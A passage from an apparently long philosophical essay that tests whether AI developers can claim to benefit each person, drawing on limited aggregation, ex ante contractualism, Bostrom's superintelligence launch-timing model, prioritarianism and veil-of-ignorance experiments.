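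| Choice | One group | Other group | Whom to save |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 death | 5 lost limbs | The five |
| 2 | 100 cases of paraplegia | 1,000 lost fingers | The thousand |
| 3 | 1 death | 1,000 lost fingers | The one |
| 4 | 100 cases of paraplegia | 5 lost limbs | The hundred |

Now suppose we must either save the first group in both choices 1 and 2, preventing one death and 100 cases of paraplegia, or save the second group in both, preventing five lost limbs and 1,000 lost fingers. The second group wins each choice separately, which suggests that it should win the combined choice too. But choices 3 and 4 involve exactly the same people, and the other side wins both, which suggests the opposite. Whichever side we save, we will go against one pair of verdicts.

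Some versions of limited aggregation have an even stranger result. Suppose we are about to prevent one death instead of 1,000 lost fingers, as in choice 3. We then learn that we can also prevent 100 cases of paraplegia if we save the dying person, or five lost limbs if we save the fingers. The case for saving the dying person has surely become stronger. But if we set the five lost limbs against the death, they outweigh it, and the lost fingers can then be set against the paraplegia and outweigh that too. We would then save the limbs and fingers instead and let the person die.

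Hart agrees that this second result would be devastating, but he thinks we can avoid it by matching each claim with the closest relevant claim on the other side. The five lost limbs are closer to paraplegia than to death, and the 100 cases of paraplegia easily outweigh them. Nothing is then left to outweigh the death, so the fingers never count, and we prevent the death and the paraplegia. Hart argues that this is also more respectful. It is easier to explain to people that we couldn't save their limbs because we were saving others from paraplegia than to explain it by pointing to a much less similar harm.

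His rule doesn't remove the conflict between separate and combined choices, and he argues that no version of limited aggregation can. He thinks the conflict is acceptable because claims affect one another when we combine them. In football, one team can have the better player in every position and still lose because the other team's players work better together. Similarly, a lost finger that counts against paraplegia may stop counting when someone's life is also at stake.

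Horton anticipated this kind of reply. He imagined that we save people by pressing buttons, with one pair on our left and another on our right. If our arms were long enough to reach both pairs at once, we would apparently face one combined choice, and if they were slightly too short, we would face two separate ones. Whom we should save would then depend on the length of our arms. Hart replies that timing is irrelevant. We have one choice if pressing a button on the left limits what we can press on the right, and two choices otherwise. This answers the objection about arm length, but two independent choices can still produce a combined result that would have been wrong to choose all at once.

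Horton (2020) uses cases involving risk in *Aggregation, Risk, and Reductio* to argue that no adequate version of limited aggregation is possible. Wu replies in *Aggregation and Reductio* that the same problem arises without risk, and that the real conflict is with certain principles about making a series of choices over time, which Wu rejects. In *The relevance view*, Mann defends limited aggregation against Patrick Tomlin's separate charge that it violates plausible requirements of consistency. Someone who just adds up everyone's welfare avoids these problems, but she has to leave Jones under the transmitter if the audience is large enough.

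The conflict would matter in practice to a company that releases many products. Each release could pass the test of limited aggregation on its own while the whole set failed. Hart would allow the company to judge the releases separately as long as none of them limited its other choices. But OpenAI's mission is about what AGI does for humanity rather than what each product does, so OpenAI would have to defend the whole set to the people who lost.

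## Can everyone benefit in expectation or in the long run?

In the ten-person case, Plan A harms a particular person, the tenth. Suppose instead that the technology will harm one of the ten at random, and nobody knows which. Each person then faces the gamble that Harsanyi's impartial observer only imagines. Each person's expected welfare is 0.9 × 60 + 0.1 × 20 = 56, up from 50, so a developer could say that Plan A benefits everyone in expectation.

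Appealing to expected benefit is a better defence than appealing to the observer, because people actually face these odds. It also seems to reconcile raising total welfare with benefiting each person. When everyone faces the same risk, each person's expected welfare equals the average, so a plan that raises the average also raises everyone's expected welfare.

But the developer knows that one of the ten will end up at 20, though not which one. Plan A benefits all ten ex ante, but ex post (judged by what then happens to them) it benefits nine and harms one.

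People sometimes count better prospects as a benefit. A smoke alarm benefits a family whose house never catches fire, because it makes them safer. But people wouldn't say that a sensible investment benefited a man who lost his savings on it.

### What if some people are more exposed?

Suppose one of the ten is a translator with a 90% chance of being the loser, and the other nine share the remaining 10% equally. Her expected welfare is 0.1 × 60 + 0.9 × 20 = 24, less than half of what she has now. Each of the others can expect about 59.6. The average is still 56, so Plan A is just as good on the aggregate reading, but it no longer benefits everyone even in expectation. The translator would gain in expectation only if her chance of being the loser were below one in four.

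People's exposure to AI differs in ways we can already partly see. A young translator and a middle-aged plumber don't face the same odds of losing their livelihoods, and averaging those odds doesn't make them equal.

Expected benefit also depends on what we know. If a new study showed that the translator was certain to be the loser, her expected welfare would fall to 20, even though the technology had not changed. A developer could therefore keep claiming that its product benefited everyone in expectation by deliberately not finding out whom it would hurt. To prevent this, we would have to require the developer to use the best information it could reasonably get, and for most large technologies that information would reveal some likely losers.

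### Should we judge a plan by prospects or by outcomes?

Philosophers who follow Scanlon in comparing individuals' complaints disagree about which complaints to compare. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* defines ex ante contractualism as the view that we should satisfy the strongest individual claim, where a claim's strength depends on how much a policy is worth, before anyone knows the outcome, to the person making the claim. Johann Frick is the view's best-known defender.

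*Contractualism and social risk* (Frick 2015) discusses the kind of vaccine choice that shows the appeal of this view. Suppose a million children will die of a disease unless we vaccinate them. One vaccine would save them all but leave each with a lasting disability. Another would give each child a 999 in 1,000 chance of full health and a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. If we compare outcomes, we have to choose the first vaccine, because about a thousand children would die under the second and their complaints would be far stronger than any complaint about a disability. But a parent thinking only of her own child might well choose the second. If every parent would, it seems odd to refuse it to all of them.

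Comparing outcomes may also rule out ordinary activities, such as delivering food by lorry. Lorries will eventually kill someone, whose complaint will be much stronger than anyone's complaint about emptier shelves. We can justify the lorries more easily if we compare each person's small risk of being run over with their large benefit from having food.

In *Decide as You Would with Full Information!*, Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve (2012) argue against relying on prospects. They imagine two ten-year-olds, Adam and Bill, who will soon go blind unless a stranger, Teresa, treats them. She has the resources to make only one of two medicines, which she will give to both boys. The table shows how well off each would be on a scale where 1 is perfect sight.

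| | Adam | Bill |
|---|---|---|
| Safe medicine | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Risky medicine, if Adam is lucky | 1 | 0.65 |
| Risky medicine, if Bill is lucky | 0.65 | 1 |

The boys are equally likely to be the lucky one, so the risky medicine has an expected value of 0.825 for each, slightly more than the safe one. But Teresa gives extra weight to whoever is worse off. If she knew which boy would be unlucky, she would choose the safe medicine for his sake, whichever boy it was. She therefore knows what she would choose with full information, even though she doesn't have it. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose the safe medicine now.

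Teresa might want to tell the unlucky boy that she did the best she could for him, given what she knew. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve reply that this defence relies on her ignorance. Someone responsible only for Bill's interests would want to know what would happen to Bill, and would object to the risky medicine if he knew Bill would be unlucky.

The same reasoning applies to Plan A. Anyone who would reject the plan if it harmed a particular person should also reject it if it harms someone at random, because she already knows she would object once she learned who the loser was. The case against Plan A is stronger than the case against the risky medicine, because the medicine leaves both boys better off than if they went blind. Someone who judges by the sum can accept this and still choose Plan A, since the total is 560 whoever loses. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument therefore doesn't refute the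 aggregate reading, but it makes that reading hard to present as a way of benefiting each person.

Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve have no objection to judging by prospects when only one person is affected or when everyone wins or loses together. In these cases, Teresa couldn't tell in advance which medicine she would choose with full information. If Adam were her only patient, for example, she would choose the risky medicine if she knew he was going to be lucky and the safe one if she knew he wasn't.

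Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also allow that someone acting for one person may have good reason to decide by that person's prospects. In 2009 an American task force recommended against routine mammograms for women in their forties, because it judged that the expected harms to each woman slightly outweighed the expected benefits. But screening would have helped the women who were going to be worst off, those with undiagnosed cancer. A doctor advising one patient shouldn't recommend a test that is expected to make that patient worse off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve think public officials, however, must also care about how health is ultimately distributed. An AI developer with a duty to humanity is more like the officials than the doctor, because it makes one decision for many people whose interests conflict.

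*Contractualism, Complaints, and Risk* proposes a third view, which discounts a person's complaint only for real chance, not for our ignorance of the outcome. A coin still in the air could land either way, but once it has landed under someone's hand, the result is settled, although we may still call the odds even. On this view, if people's jobs and skills already determine who will lose from AI, the tenth person's complaint should count in full even if nobody can yet identify her. That seems right for the translator, whose losses wouldn't be a matter of chance, but the view would be hard to apply because we rarely know how much of the future is settled.

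*Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* argues that ex ante contractualists also can't explain why victims of risky but socially useful practices should receive compensation. If the tenth person's good prospects were enough to justify Plan A to her, it is unclear why she should be compensated once she has lost, though most people would think she should.

### Is a fair chance enough?

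In 1967 the economist Peter Diamond objected that Harsanyi's sum leaves out the fairness of tossing a coin for something that only one of two people can have. *Fairness and risk attitudes* quotes him as saying that the toss gives each of them a "fair shake".

In the ten-person case, a developer could choose the loser by lottery or always choose the translator. Total welfare is 560 either way, so a developer who cares only about the total has no reason to prefer the lottery. But the lottery gives everyone an expected welfare of 56, while always choosing the translator leaves that person with only 20. Diamond seems right to object that it is unfair to give one person no chance of avoiding the loss when a lottery would produce the same total.

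One reply is that a sum can include fairness if we describe outcomes more fully. Ending up at 20 after a fair lottery is then a different outcome from ending up at 20 because the developer singled you out, and we can rank the first higher. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve use this method to show that Teresa can care about fair chances and still decide as she would with full information. This makes the theory consistent, but the total no longer measures only welfare.

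Caring about people's chances can also seem to require endless lotteries. Once a coin has landed, the loser has no chance left, which seems to be a reason to toss it again. Fleurbaey mentions this objection in *Assessing risky social situations*, along with Epstein and Segal's answer that we should compare people's chances at one relevant time. On their view, one fair toss is enough because it has given everyone a chance.

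A fair chance can therefore give the tenth person less to complain about, but it doesn't make her better off. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve point out that having had a chance at a benefit doesn't compensate anyone for the welfare she missed, even though she was treated fairly.

### Does everyone come out ahead in the long run?

A long series of decisions might leave nobody worse off overall, even if each decision is sure to harm someone. In 1941 John Hicks suggested that if a community made every change that passed his compensation test, almost everyone would probably be better off after enough time. A. Mitchell Polinsky developed the idea in a 1972 paper on what he called probabilistic compensation. Nobody pays the losers, but people who lose from one change gain from others.

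Suppose that each decision gives a person 10 points with probability 0.9 and takes away 30 with probability 0.1, as in the random version of Plan A, and that the results are independent. After 100 decisions, someone who has lost *k* times has a net gain of 10 × (100 − *k*) − 30*k* = 1,000 − 40*k* points. She is behind only if she has lost at least 26 times, while the average person has lost ten times.

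| Decisions | Losses that put a person behind | Chance of being behind | People behind, out of eight billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10% | 800 million |
| 10 | 3 or more | 7% | 560 million |
| 20 | 6 or more | 1.1% | 90 million |
| 50 | 13 or more | 0.1% | 8 million |
| 100 | 26 or more | 0.0004% | 33,000 |

After 100 decisions, the chance of being behind is about four in a million. That is still 33,000 people, so the developer would have broken a literal promise to benefit everyone, but "nearly everyone benefits" would understate the result. The result also weakens Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument in this kind of case, because full information would always reveal someone who loses from a single decision but almost nobody who loses overall from the whole series.

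The argument that everyone benefits in the long run assumes that losses don't keep falling on the same people. Suppose each decision gives nine people 10 points each and takes 30 points from a tenth. If the same person loses every time, then after 100 decisions she is 3,000 points behind, while the other nine are each 1,000 points ahead.

A weaker pattern can still leave many people behind. Suppose one-tenth of people have a 30% chance of losing each time and everyone else has a chance of about 8%, which keeps the average at 10%. People in the exposed group lose 2 points per decision on average, so repetition hurts them. Their chance of being behind rises from 30% after one decision to 62% after ten and 84% after 100. In a world of eight billion people, about 670 million would then be behind.

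Zerbe and Scott, in *(Almost) Everybody Wins*, found a similar effect when they simulated series of public projects, each with benefits greater than its costs. They chose the beneficiaries of each project at random but divided the costs according to how much Americans in different tax brackets pay. After about 20 projects, roughly 90% of people had gained overall. Further projects hardly raised that figure, because the top 10% of taxpayers bore about 70% of the costs every time but were no more likely than anyone else to benefit.

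Few people would worry much about those losers, who were the richest people in the simulation, but the pattern would be the same if the people who kept losing were poor. Zerbe and Scott still regard their argument as a better defence of cost-benefit analysis than the potential compensation test, but they admit that real-world gains and losses aren't spread randomly, partly because of political patronage. If Amodei is right that AI will disrupt similar jobs together, a worker's second loss won't be independent of her first.

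The argument also assumes that people who lose can go on to win. Suppose that after one loss a person gets nothing from later decisions, perhaps because she never works again. If she loses on any of the first three decisions, she won't have gained enough to cover the loss and will stay behind for good. The chance of that is 1 − 0.9³, or about 27%, however many decisions follow. If each decision instead carried a 1 in 1,000 risk of killing her, she would have a 9.5% chance of dying over 100 decisions, and no later gain could make up for that.

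A developer that releases many modest products might be able to use the long-run argument for some of them. The argument is much weaker for the arrival of AGI, the focus of OpenAI's mission, because if AGI transforms the economy once, there may be no series of similar changes to even out the results.

### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has long warned that AI could cause human extinction, uses expected benefit in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) to ask when launching superintelligence would be best for people alive today. He calls this perspective person-affecting because it leaves out people who might exist in the future. About 170,000 people die every day, so he compares the launch to risky surgery for a fatal disease, not to Russian roulette.

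His simplest model compares launching superintelligence now with never launching it. Without it, the average person has about 40 years left. If the launch goes well, he assumes that medicine will keep everyone's yearly risk of death as low as a healthy 20-year-old's, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If it goes badly, everyone dies at once. If the probability of disaster is *x*, launching raises life expectancy when (1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40, which is true for any risk below about 97%. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be about 33%.

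Waiting might make the launch safer, so Bostrom also looks for the best date. Let *m*₀ be the yearly risk of death before the launch (1 in 40) and *m*₁ the risk after a successful one (1 in 1,400). Let *p*₀ be the risk of disaster today, and suppose that safety research reduces it continuously at a rate *r*. Someone's life expectancy if the launch comes after *t* years is

(1 − e^(−*m*₀*t*))/*m*₀ + e^(−*m*₀*t*) × (1 − *p*₀e^(−*rt*))/*m*₁.

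The first term is the number of years she can expect to live before the launch. The second is her chance of surviving until then, multiplied by the chance that the launch succeeds and by the 1,400 years that follow. Life expectancy is highest if the launch comes when the risk of disaster has fallen to

(*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*),

or immediately if the risk is already lower. If safety research cuts the risk by 10% a year, this threshold is about 19%. Starting from a 50% risk, the best wait is 9.4 years. A 19% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to about 1.5 billion expected deaths, yet launching at that point would maximise the average life expectancy of people alive today.

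The results are sensitive to the assumptions. If the risk is 50% and safety research makes no progress, launching immediately is best in the model. If people also value each later year 3% less than the one before, never launching is best, but if life after the launch is twice as good as well, launching immediately is best again. In more complex versions, Bostrom assumes that safety research will advance fastest once researchers have the finished system to study. In many of these, it is best to develop the system quickly and then pause for a few months or years before deploying it.

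Bostrom recognises that the best date differs from person to person. Old and sick people should generally want an earlier launch because they may not survive a delay, and poor people should too because they have less to lose. Young, healthy and comfortable people have less reason to hurry. Applying his formula to someone with 5 years left to live and someone with 60 gives a rough idea of the conflict, assuming that the risk of disaster starts at 50% and falls by 10% a year.

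| Remaining life expectancy without superintelligence | If the launch is now | If the launch is in 13 years |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 700 years | 95 years |
| 60 years | 700 years | 996 years |

The figures are only illustrative, because the formula assumes that a person's yearly risk of death stays constant until the launch, which is unrealistic for someone young. Both people can expect to gain from either launch date compared with no launch. But whichever date the developer chooses, one of them would have had much better prospects under the other date. The claim that superintelligence benefits everyone in expectation is therefore easier to defend if the alternative is never building it than if the alternative is building it later.

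In the simple model, everyone lives or everyone dies, so Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve's argument about unequal outcomes doesn't apply. But Bostrom notes that we could also interpret the risk as the expected share of humanity that dies. Suppose a launch were certain to kill a random 97% of people and let the remaining 3% live for 1,400 years. Each person's life expectancy would be 42 years, two more than without the launch. A launch with a 97% chance of killing everyone and a 3% chance of letting everyone live for 1,400 years would give the same life expectancy, so by that measure alone the two launches are equally good for everybody. But hardly anyone would say that a developer benefited all of humanity by choosing the first launch, knowing it would kill more than 7.7 billion people so that about 240 million could live much longer.

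Bostrom warns that his analysis in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* leaves out a great deal, and he doesn't offer it as a policy recommendation. Critics of the online version replied that it leaves out too much. One commenter pointed out that, by the same reasoning, earlier generations should have staked everything on very slim chances of immortality. Another argued that the model omits an outcome worse than extinction, in which a few powerful people control the AI and keep everyone else in servitude. In that case, not every survivor would benefit from surviving.

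Jan Kulveit objected that people want things other than long, healthy lives, such as a future for their children, and that the surgery comparison leaves out the patient's own wishes. Bostrom answered that a patient can make the final decision and still find it useful to know the trade-offs. He also wrote that he would defend the person-affecting perspective only as a possible part of a more complicated view, not as the correct one.

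Patients can refuse surgery, but nobody could opt out of a disaster that killed everyone. Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, criticises Bostrom for not discussing consent. He suspects that most ordinary people wouldn't accept even a 1% risk of extinction for a chance of living to 1,000. He thinks that building superintelligence should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population, though he doesn't demand unanimity, because that would amount to a ban. Even with majority consent, the people who voted against it would have to take the same risk as everyone else.

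## Would extra weight for the worst-off protect each person?

Adding up welfare often favours giving to the poor, even without giving their welfare more weight, because extra money usually does more good for people who have little of it. Bentham relied on this pattern, which economists call diminishing marginal utility.

This is only a generalisation about money, and it has exceptions. *Equality or Priority?* (Parfit 1995) discusses Thomas Nagel's case of a parent with one healthy child and one who has a painful handicap. The parent can choose the city, where the second child could get special treatment, or a suburb, where the first child would flourish. Parfit puts the children's welfare at 20 and 10 in the city and at 25 and 9 in the suburb. The total is higher in the suburb, at 34 rather than 30, so a utilitarian parent moves there, although the second child is much worse off than the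 first in both places.

Diminishing marginal utility can't help the tenth person under Plan A either. Her fall from 50 to 20 is a loss of welfare, not money, so the figures already reflect how much a dollar means to her. To give her loss extra weight, we have to believe welfare itself matters more when it goes to people who have little of it.

### Prioritarianism

This is prioritarianism, the view that Harsanyi's more cautious observers took and that Parfit called the Priority View. Parfit suggested that extra welfare has "diminishing marginal moral importance" for people whose lives are going well, just as extra money does less good for people who are rich. This differs from valuing equality. Parfit compares badly off people to people at high altitudes, who would struggle to breathe even if nobody else were lower down. Likewise, a prioritarian would care just as much about the tenth person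 at 20 if nobody else were better off.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prioritarianism as a Theory of Value* (2025) defines the view with a formula. A prioritarian ranks outcomes by

*g*(*w*₁) + *g*(*w*₂) + … + *g*(*w*ₙ),

where *g* is a function that rises with welfare, but more and more slowly. If we take 5 points from someone at 60 and give them to someone at 20, total welfare stays the same and a utilitarian is indifferent. A prioritarian thinks the transfer is an improvement, because *g* rises more between 20 and 25 than it falls between 60 and 55.

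The formula leaves open how much priority to give. Adler and Treich (2015), in *Prioritarianism and Climate Change*, describe the Atkinson form, named after the economist Anthony Atkinson, as the standard choice:

*g*(*w*) = *w*^(1 − γ)/(1 − γ), or log *w* when γ is 1.

γ sets how strongly the formula favors the worst-off. When γ is 0, the formula is a plain sum. When γ is 1, an extra point counts twice as much for someone at 25 as for someone at 50, and when γ is 2, it counts four times as much. The table applies four versions of the formula to the ten-person case, and only scores in the same row are comparable.

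| γ | Each person's score | No plan | Plan A | Plan B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | *w* | 500 | 560 | 540 |
| 1 | log *w* | 39.12 | 39.84 | 39.89 |
| 2 | −1/*w* | −0.200 | −0.200 | −0.185 |
| 3 | −1/(2*w*²) | −0.0020 | −0.0025 | −0.0017 |

The middle two rows match the results for Harsanyi's cautious observers. With logarithms, Plan B comes out narrowly ahead, and with −1/*w*, Plan A is no better than doing nothing. When γ is 3, Plan A is worse than doing nothing. So in this case, enough priority for the worst-off protects the tenth person.

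However, Plan B's narrow win depends on where zero is. Adler and Treich point out that the Atkinson form needs a ratio scale, which is one with a meaningful zero, like height or weight. Suppose we put zero 10 points too high, so everyone's true score is 10 points higher than we thought. Plan A then leaves nine people at 70 and one at 30, while Plan B leaves everyone at 64. The logarithms now add up to 41.64 for Plan A and 41.59 for Plan B, so Plan A wins. Moving the zero wouldn't change how a plain sum ranks the plans. A developer that gave extra weight to the worst-off would therefore need to know more about people's welfare than one that simply added it up.

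### How many winners outweigh one loser?

The tenth person's protection also depends on how many other people there are. Suppose twenty people start at 50. Plan A raises nineteen of them to 60 and lowers one to 20, the same drop as in the group of ten, while Plan B raises all twenty to 54. With −1/*w*, Plan A totals about −0.367 and Plan B about −0.370, so Plan A ranks higher.

The same thing happens with any function *g* that gives her loss a finite weight. Each winner adds *g*(60) − *g*(50) to the score, and the loser subtracts *g*(50) − *g*(20). With *k* winners, Plan A beats doing nothing whenever

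*k* × [*g*(60) − *g*(50)] > *g*(50) − *g*(20).

The amount in square brackets may be tiny, but it is more than zero, and the loss on the right stays the same as the population grows. A large enough number of winners therefore always outweighs that loss. To compare Plan A with Plan B, we replace 50 with 54 and reach the same conclusion.

| γ | Winners needed for A to beat doing nothing | Winners needed for A to beat B |
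|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 |
| 1 | 6 | 10 |
| 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 3 | 18 | 34 |
| 10 | 4,731 | 12,447 |

When γ is 10, an extra point matters about a thousand times as much for someone at 25 as for someone at 50. Even this extreme degree of priority would allow a developer to take 30 points each from more than a million and a half people in a world of eight billion. Parfit accepted that large enough benefits to better-off people could outweigh benefits to the worse off, and wrote that we have to use our judgement about how large is enough.

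The one exception is a plan that takes someone all the way to zero. Logarithms and −1/*w* both fall without limit as welfare approaches zero, so no number of winners could make up for that loss. But enough winners could still make up for a loss that left the person at 1, so the exception offers little protection.

Prioritarianism can also give a loser less protection than a plain sum does. Suppose a successful translator's welfare falls from 90 to 60, while other people's rises from 50 to 60. On a plain sum, it takes three winners to cancel out her loss of 30. With −1/*w*, two winners are enough to outweigh it, because she started out so well off. Many people whose jobs AI threatens have comfortable lives, and a prioritarian would give their losses less weight than equal losses to the poor. That may be a fair way to set priorities, but it doesn't bring the developer closer to benefiting each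 of them.

### Putting the worst-off first

Someone who finds these trade-offs unacceptable could rank outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person, a rule known as maximin. Plan B then comes first and Plan A last, and Plan A would stay last even if it raised a billion people to 60.

Maximin protects each person in the ten-person case only because everyone starts at 50, so the minimum can't rise unless everyone gains. Suppose instead that nine people start at 50 and the tenth at 90, and that a plan would move the nine to 51 and the tenth to 55. Maximin favours this plan because the minimum rises by one point, even though the tenth person loses 35 points and the total falls from 540 to 514.

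Maximin can also demand a great deal from people who are only slightly better off than the worst-off person. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers a similar principle, leximin, which breaks ties by comparing the second-worst-off people, then the third, and so on. Suppose Darsh and thousands of other people have the same serious illness, and Darsh also gets headaches. If we can either cure all the others or stop Darsh's headaches from getting slightly worse, leximin implies that we should help Darsh.

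*Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (Hibbard, 2014) considers a powerful AI that would model each person to estimate how they would rate possible futures, from 0 to 1. It could then maximise the average rating or the lowest one. Hibbard thought it politically unrealistic for an AI to help only the least contented people, and he worried about people whom nothing would satisfy. Deaths would also make the lowest rating a poor goal. If the AI rated a dead person's future at 0, one unavoidable death would fix the minimum at 0, and nothing the AI did for anyone else would raise it. If it left the dead out, it could raise the minimum by killing the unhappiest person.

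Hibbard chose a prioritarian sum and noted that how well it protects minorities depends on the function used. His function assigns each person a value between 0 and 1, so one person's death can't lower the sum by more than 1. Enough small gains to other people would outweigh that loss, whatever the function's shape.

A compromise is to give absolute priority only to people below some threshold. If the threshold were 30, no gains to people above it could justify leaving the tenth person at 20, but such gains could still justify cutting her from 50 to 31.

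No impartial rule of this kind can guarantee that each person benefits. Suppose Ann is at 80 and Bob is at 20. If they swap places, the rule ranks the outcome as equally good, because it ignores who is at which level. If each then gains one point, the rule ranks the outcome as better, because both have gained. So it must rank Ann at 21 and Bob at 81 above the original situation, although Ann has lost 59 points. The argument applies to plain sums, prioritarian sums and leximin, so a promise to benefit each person has to take account of where that person started.

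A developer could secure a benefit for each person by considering only plans that benefit everyone, then choosing the one with the highest total. In the ten-person case, it would choose Plan B. The requirement that everyone benefit is what secures each person's benefit, and the total only helps the developer choose among plans that already keep the promise. A weaker requirement, that nobody loses, would prevent harm but could leave some people with no benefit.

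### A sum and a separate test

Song, Shahkar and colleagues (2025) study these two goals separately in *Human-AI Collaboration with Misaligned Preferences*. In their model, an algorithm shortlists options, such as films or driving routes, and a person chooses from the shortlist. People have different tastes and sometimes misjudge what they would like best. Utilitarian welfare is the expected benefit to each type of user, weighted by how common that type is. The algorithm achieves "uplift" only if every type of user can expect to do better with it than by choosing alone.

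The paper's first example shows how a shortlist can help. Alice picks her best route 90% of the time and otherwise picks the second-best by mistake. If the app hides the second-best route, she always picks the best one. Suppose 99 users in 100 are like Alice, but the other prefers the hidden route and would have picked it 90% of the time. Hiding it raises the average chance of picking one's favourite route from 90% to 99%, but reduces that user's chance to zero. Song and colleagues use the same 99-to-1 split to explain why maximising welfare can hurt a minority.

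They prove that maximising total welfare never requires randomness, but achieving uplift sometimes does. If the app occasionally shows the hidden route, the minority can take it, and most other users will see that they don't want it. Sometimes uplift is impossible because people's favourites differ too much to fit on one shortlist. But if each person values only one option, and at least one option is nobody's favourite, a list of all the favourites benefits everyone.

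Finding the welfare-maximising algorithm and deciding whether uplift is possible are both NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every large case efficiently. But the researchers could find the welfare-maximising algorithm for 20 options and 720 types of user in under three minutes.

Requiring uplift usually lowered the total, but not always by much. In one simulation with six options, the requirement lowered the total by at most about 3.5%, from 0.989 to 0.954. The researchers also designed menus of three using a survey in which about 5,000 people ranked kinds of sushi. At most levels of accuracy, the menu with the highest total welfare benefited substantially fewer people than the menu designed to benefit as many as possible. Once people were good at recognising what they liked, no single menu benefited everyone.

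Losing a favourite sushi is far less serious than losing a livelihood. Uplift is also slightly weaker than the each-person reading, because it concerns what each type of user can expect, and an individual can still be unlucky. The model also assumes that everyone cares equally about getting their favourite. Even so, it shows that a developer can measure both whether a system raises the total and whether it helps every group, and that a higher total doesn't establish that every group is better off.

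### What do people choose when they don't know who they will be?

Like Harsanyi, Rawls asked what people would choose if they didn't know their own place in society, a condition he called the veil of ignorance. But he expected them to put the worst-off first rather than maximise average utility. Frohlich and Oppenheimer (1992), in *Choosing Justice*, tested both predictions on groups of five students at universities in Canada, the United States and Poland.

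The students compared four principles for distributing income. The table shows which distribution ranks highest under each principle, using a sample set from the instructions and assuming that the five income classes in each distribution are equally large. Students had to set their own limits for the floor and the range, so I used $14,000 for the floor and $15,000 for the range.

| Principle | Poorest | Richest | Average |
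|---|---|---|---|
| Highest average | $12,000 | $32,000 | $21,600 |
| Highest average with a floor of $14,000 | $14,000 | $31,000 | $21,200 |
| Highest average with a gap of at most $15,000 | $13,000 | $28,000 | $20,000 |
| Highest floor | $15,000 | $21,000 | $18,200 |

In the basic version, students passed a test on the principles and practised with small sums of real money. Each group then discussed the principles for about 25 minutes on average and voted by secret ballot. If the group agreed unanimously on a principle, the researchers picked a distribution that fitted it and assigned each student to an income class at random. If it did not, the researchers picked a distribution at random.

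Across 98 experiments, 81 groups chose a principle. About three-quarters of them chose the highest average with a floor, ten chose the highest average alone, and one chose the highest floor. The pattern was similar at all four universities. The 81 groups included some whose instructions never mentioned justice and some that had to divide up losses from a $40 credit. Of the 83 groups that needed a unanimous vote, seven failed to agree. All seven were in Warsaw, where the organisers had mistakenly asked groups to vote after five minutes.

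The students wanted to protect people at the bottom without removing the incentive to work. One wanted to be rich but added, "I don't want the feeling that there are people hungry". In North America, the average income floor at each university was between about $10,300 and $11,300 a year, slightly above what the researchers treated as the poverty level. In Warsaw, it was nearly $20,000.

These results count against maximin as a prediction, but they are less of a problem for Harsanyi than they seem, because he made a prediction about average utility and the students voted on average income. Given diminishing marginal utility, someone who wanted the highest average utility might well give up $400 of average income to raise the poorest from $12,000 to $14,000. So the students' choices are compatible with the aggregate reading, as long as the developer measures welfare rather than money.

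The experiment doesn't support the each-person reading. With a floor of $11,000, a household's income could still fall from $80,000 to $12,000. The experiment couldn't directly test people's views on such losses, because in most versions the researchers assigned incomes at random, so nobody had an earlier income to lose.

### Choosing a principle for an AI assistant

For *Using the Veil of Ignorance to align AI systems* (2023), Weidinger, McKee and colleagues, a team based mainly at DeepMind, ran five studies with 2,508 people recruited online. Each participant joined a group of four that harvested trees, with more trees in some fields than in others. The other three players were bots, though in most of the studies participants thought these players were human. Participants chose whether an AI assistant would follow the principle of harvesting as many trees as possible, which meant helping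 players in the richest fields, or of helping the most disadvantaged players. Only some participants knew which field they had when they chose.

In the first study, the odds of choosing to help the disadvantaged were 9.3 times as high behind the veil, but this estimate was very uncertain because the study had only 239 participants. Two larger studies, with about 890 people each, found odds 2.6 times as high in a repeat of the original task and 2.2 times as high when participants harvested the trees themselves in a video game. The effect also appeared in a fourth study, in which participants knew that the other players were bots. The fifth study replaced the descriptions of the principles with the labels "Principle A" and "Principle B", and found no clear effect. People's choices may therefore depend on the wording of the options.

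After the harvest, the researchers gave participants a new field and asked them to choose again. Some who had chosen to help the disadvantaged would now gain more from the other principle. In the second study, 66% of the people in this group who had first chosen behind the veil kept their original choice, compared with 30% of those who had known their position. Among people who had chosen the largest harvest and would now gain by switching, 29% of those who had been behind the veil and 33% of the others kept their choice.

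Participants' reasons also differ from those of Harsanyi's observer, who thinks about what she can expect for herself. In the first study, mentions of fairness accounted for about half of the variation in choices behind the veil, by the researchers' measure, and attitudes to risk for 6.5%. But participants explained their choices after making them, so some may have been justifying decisions they had made for other reasons.

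Weidinger and colleagues offered only two principles, so participants couldn't choose a floor, as most of the students had. The paper describes recruitment in detail for the first four studies, and all the participants in those studies lived in Britain. People elsewhere might choose differently. More importantly for the developers' promise, the assistant could only add trees, so participants never had to decide whether some people should lose so that others could gain more. They also couldn't choose to benefit everyone, because each principle directed the assistant's help towards some players and away from others. The researchers suggest that future studies include the principle "provide equal benefits to everyone".
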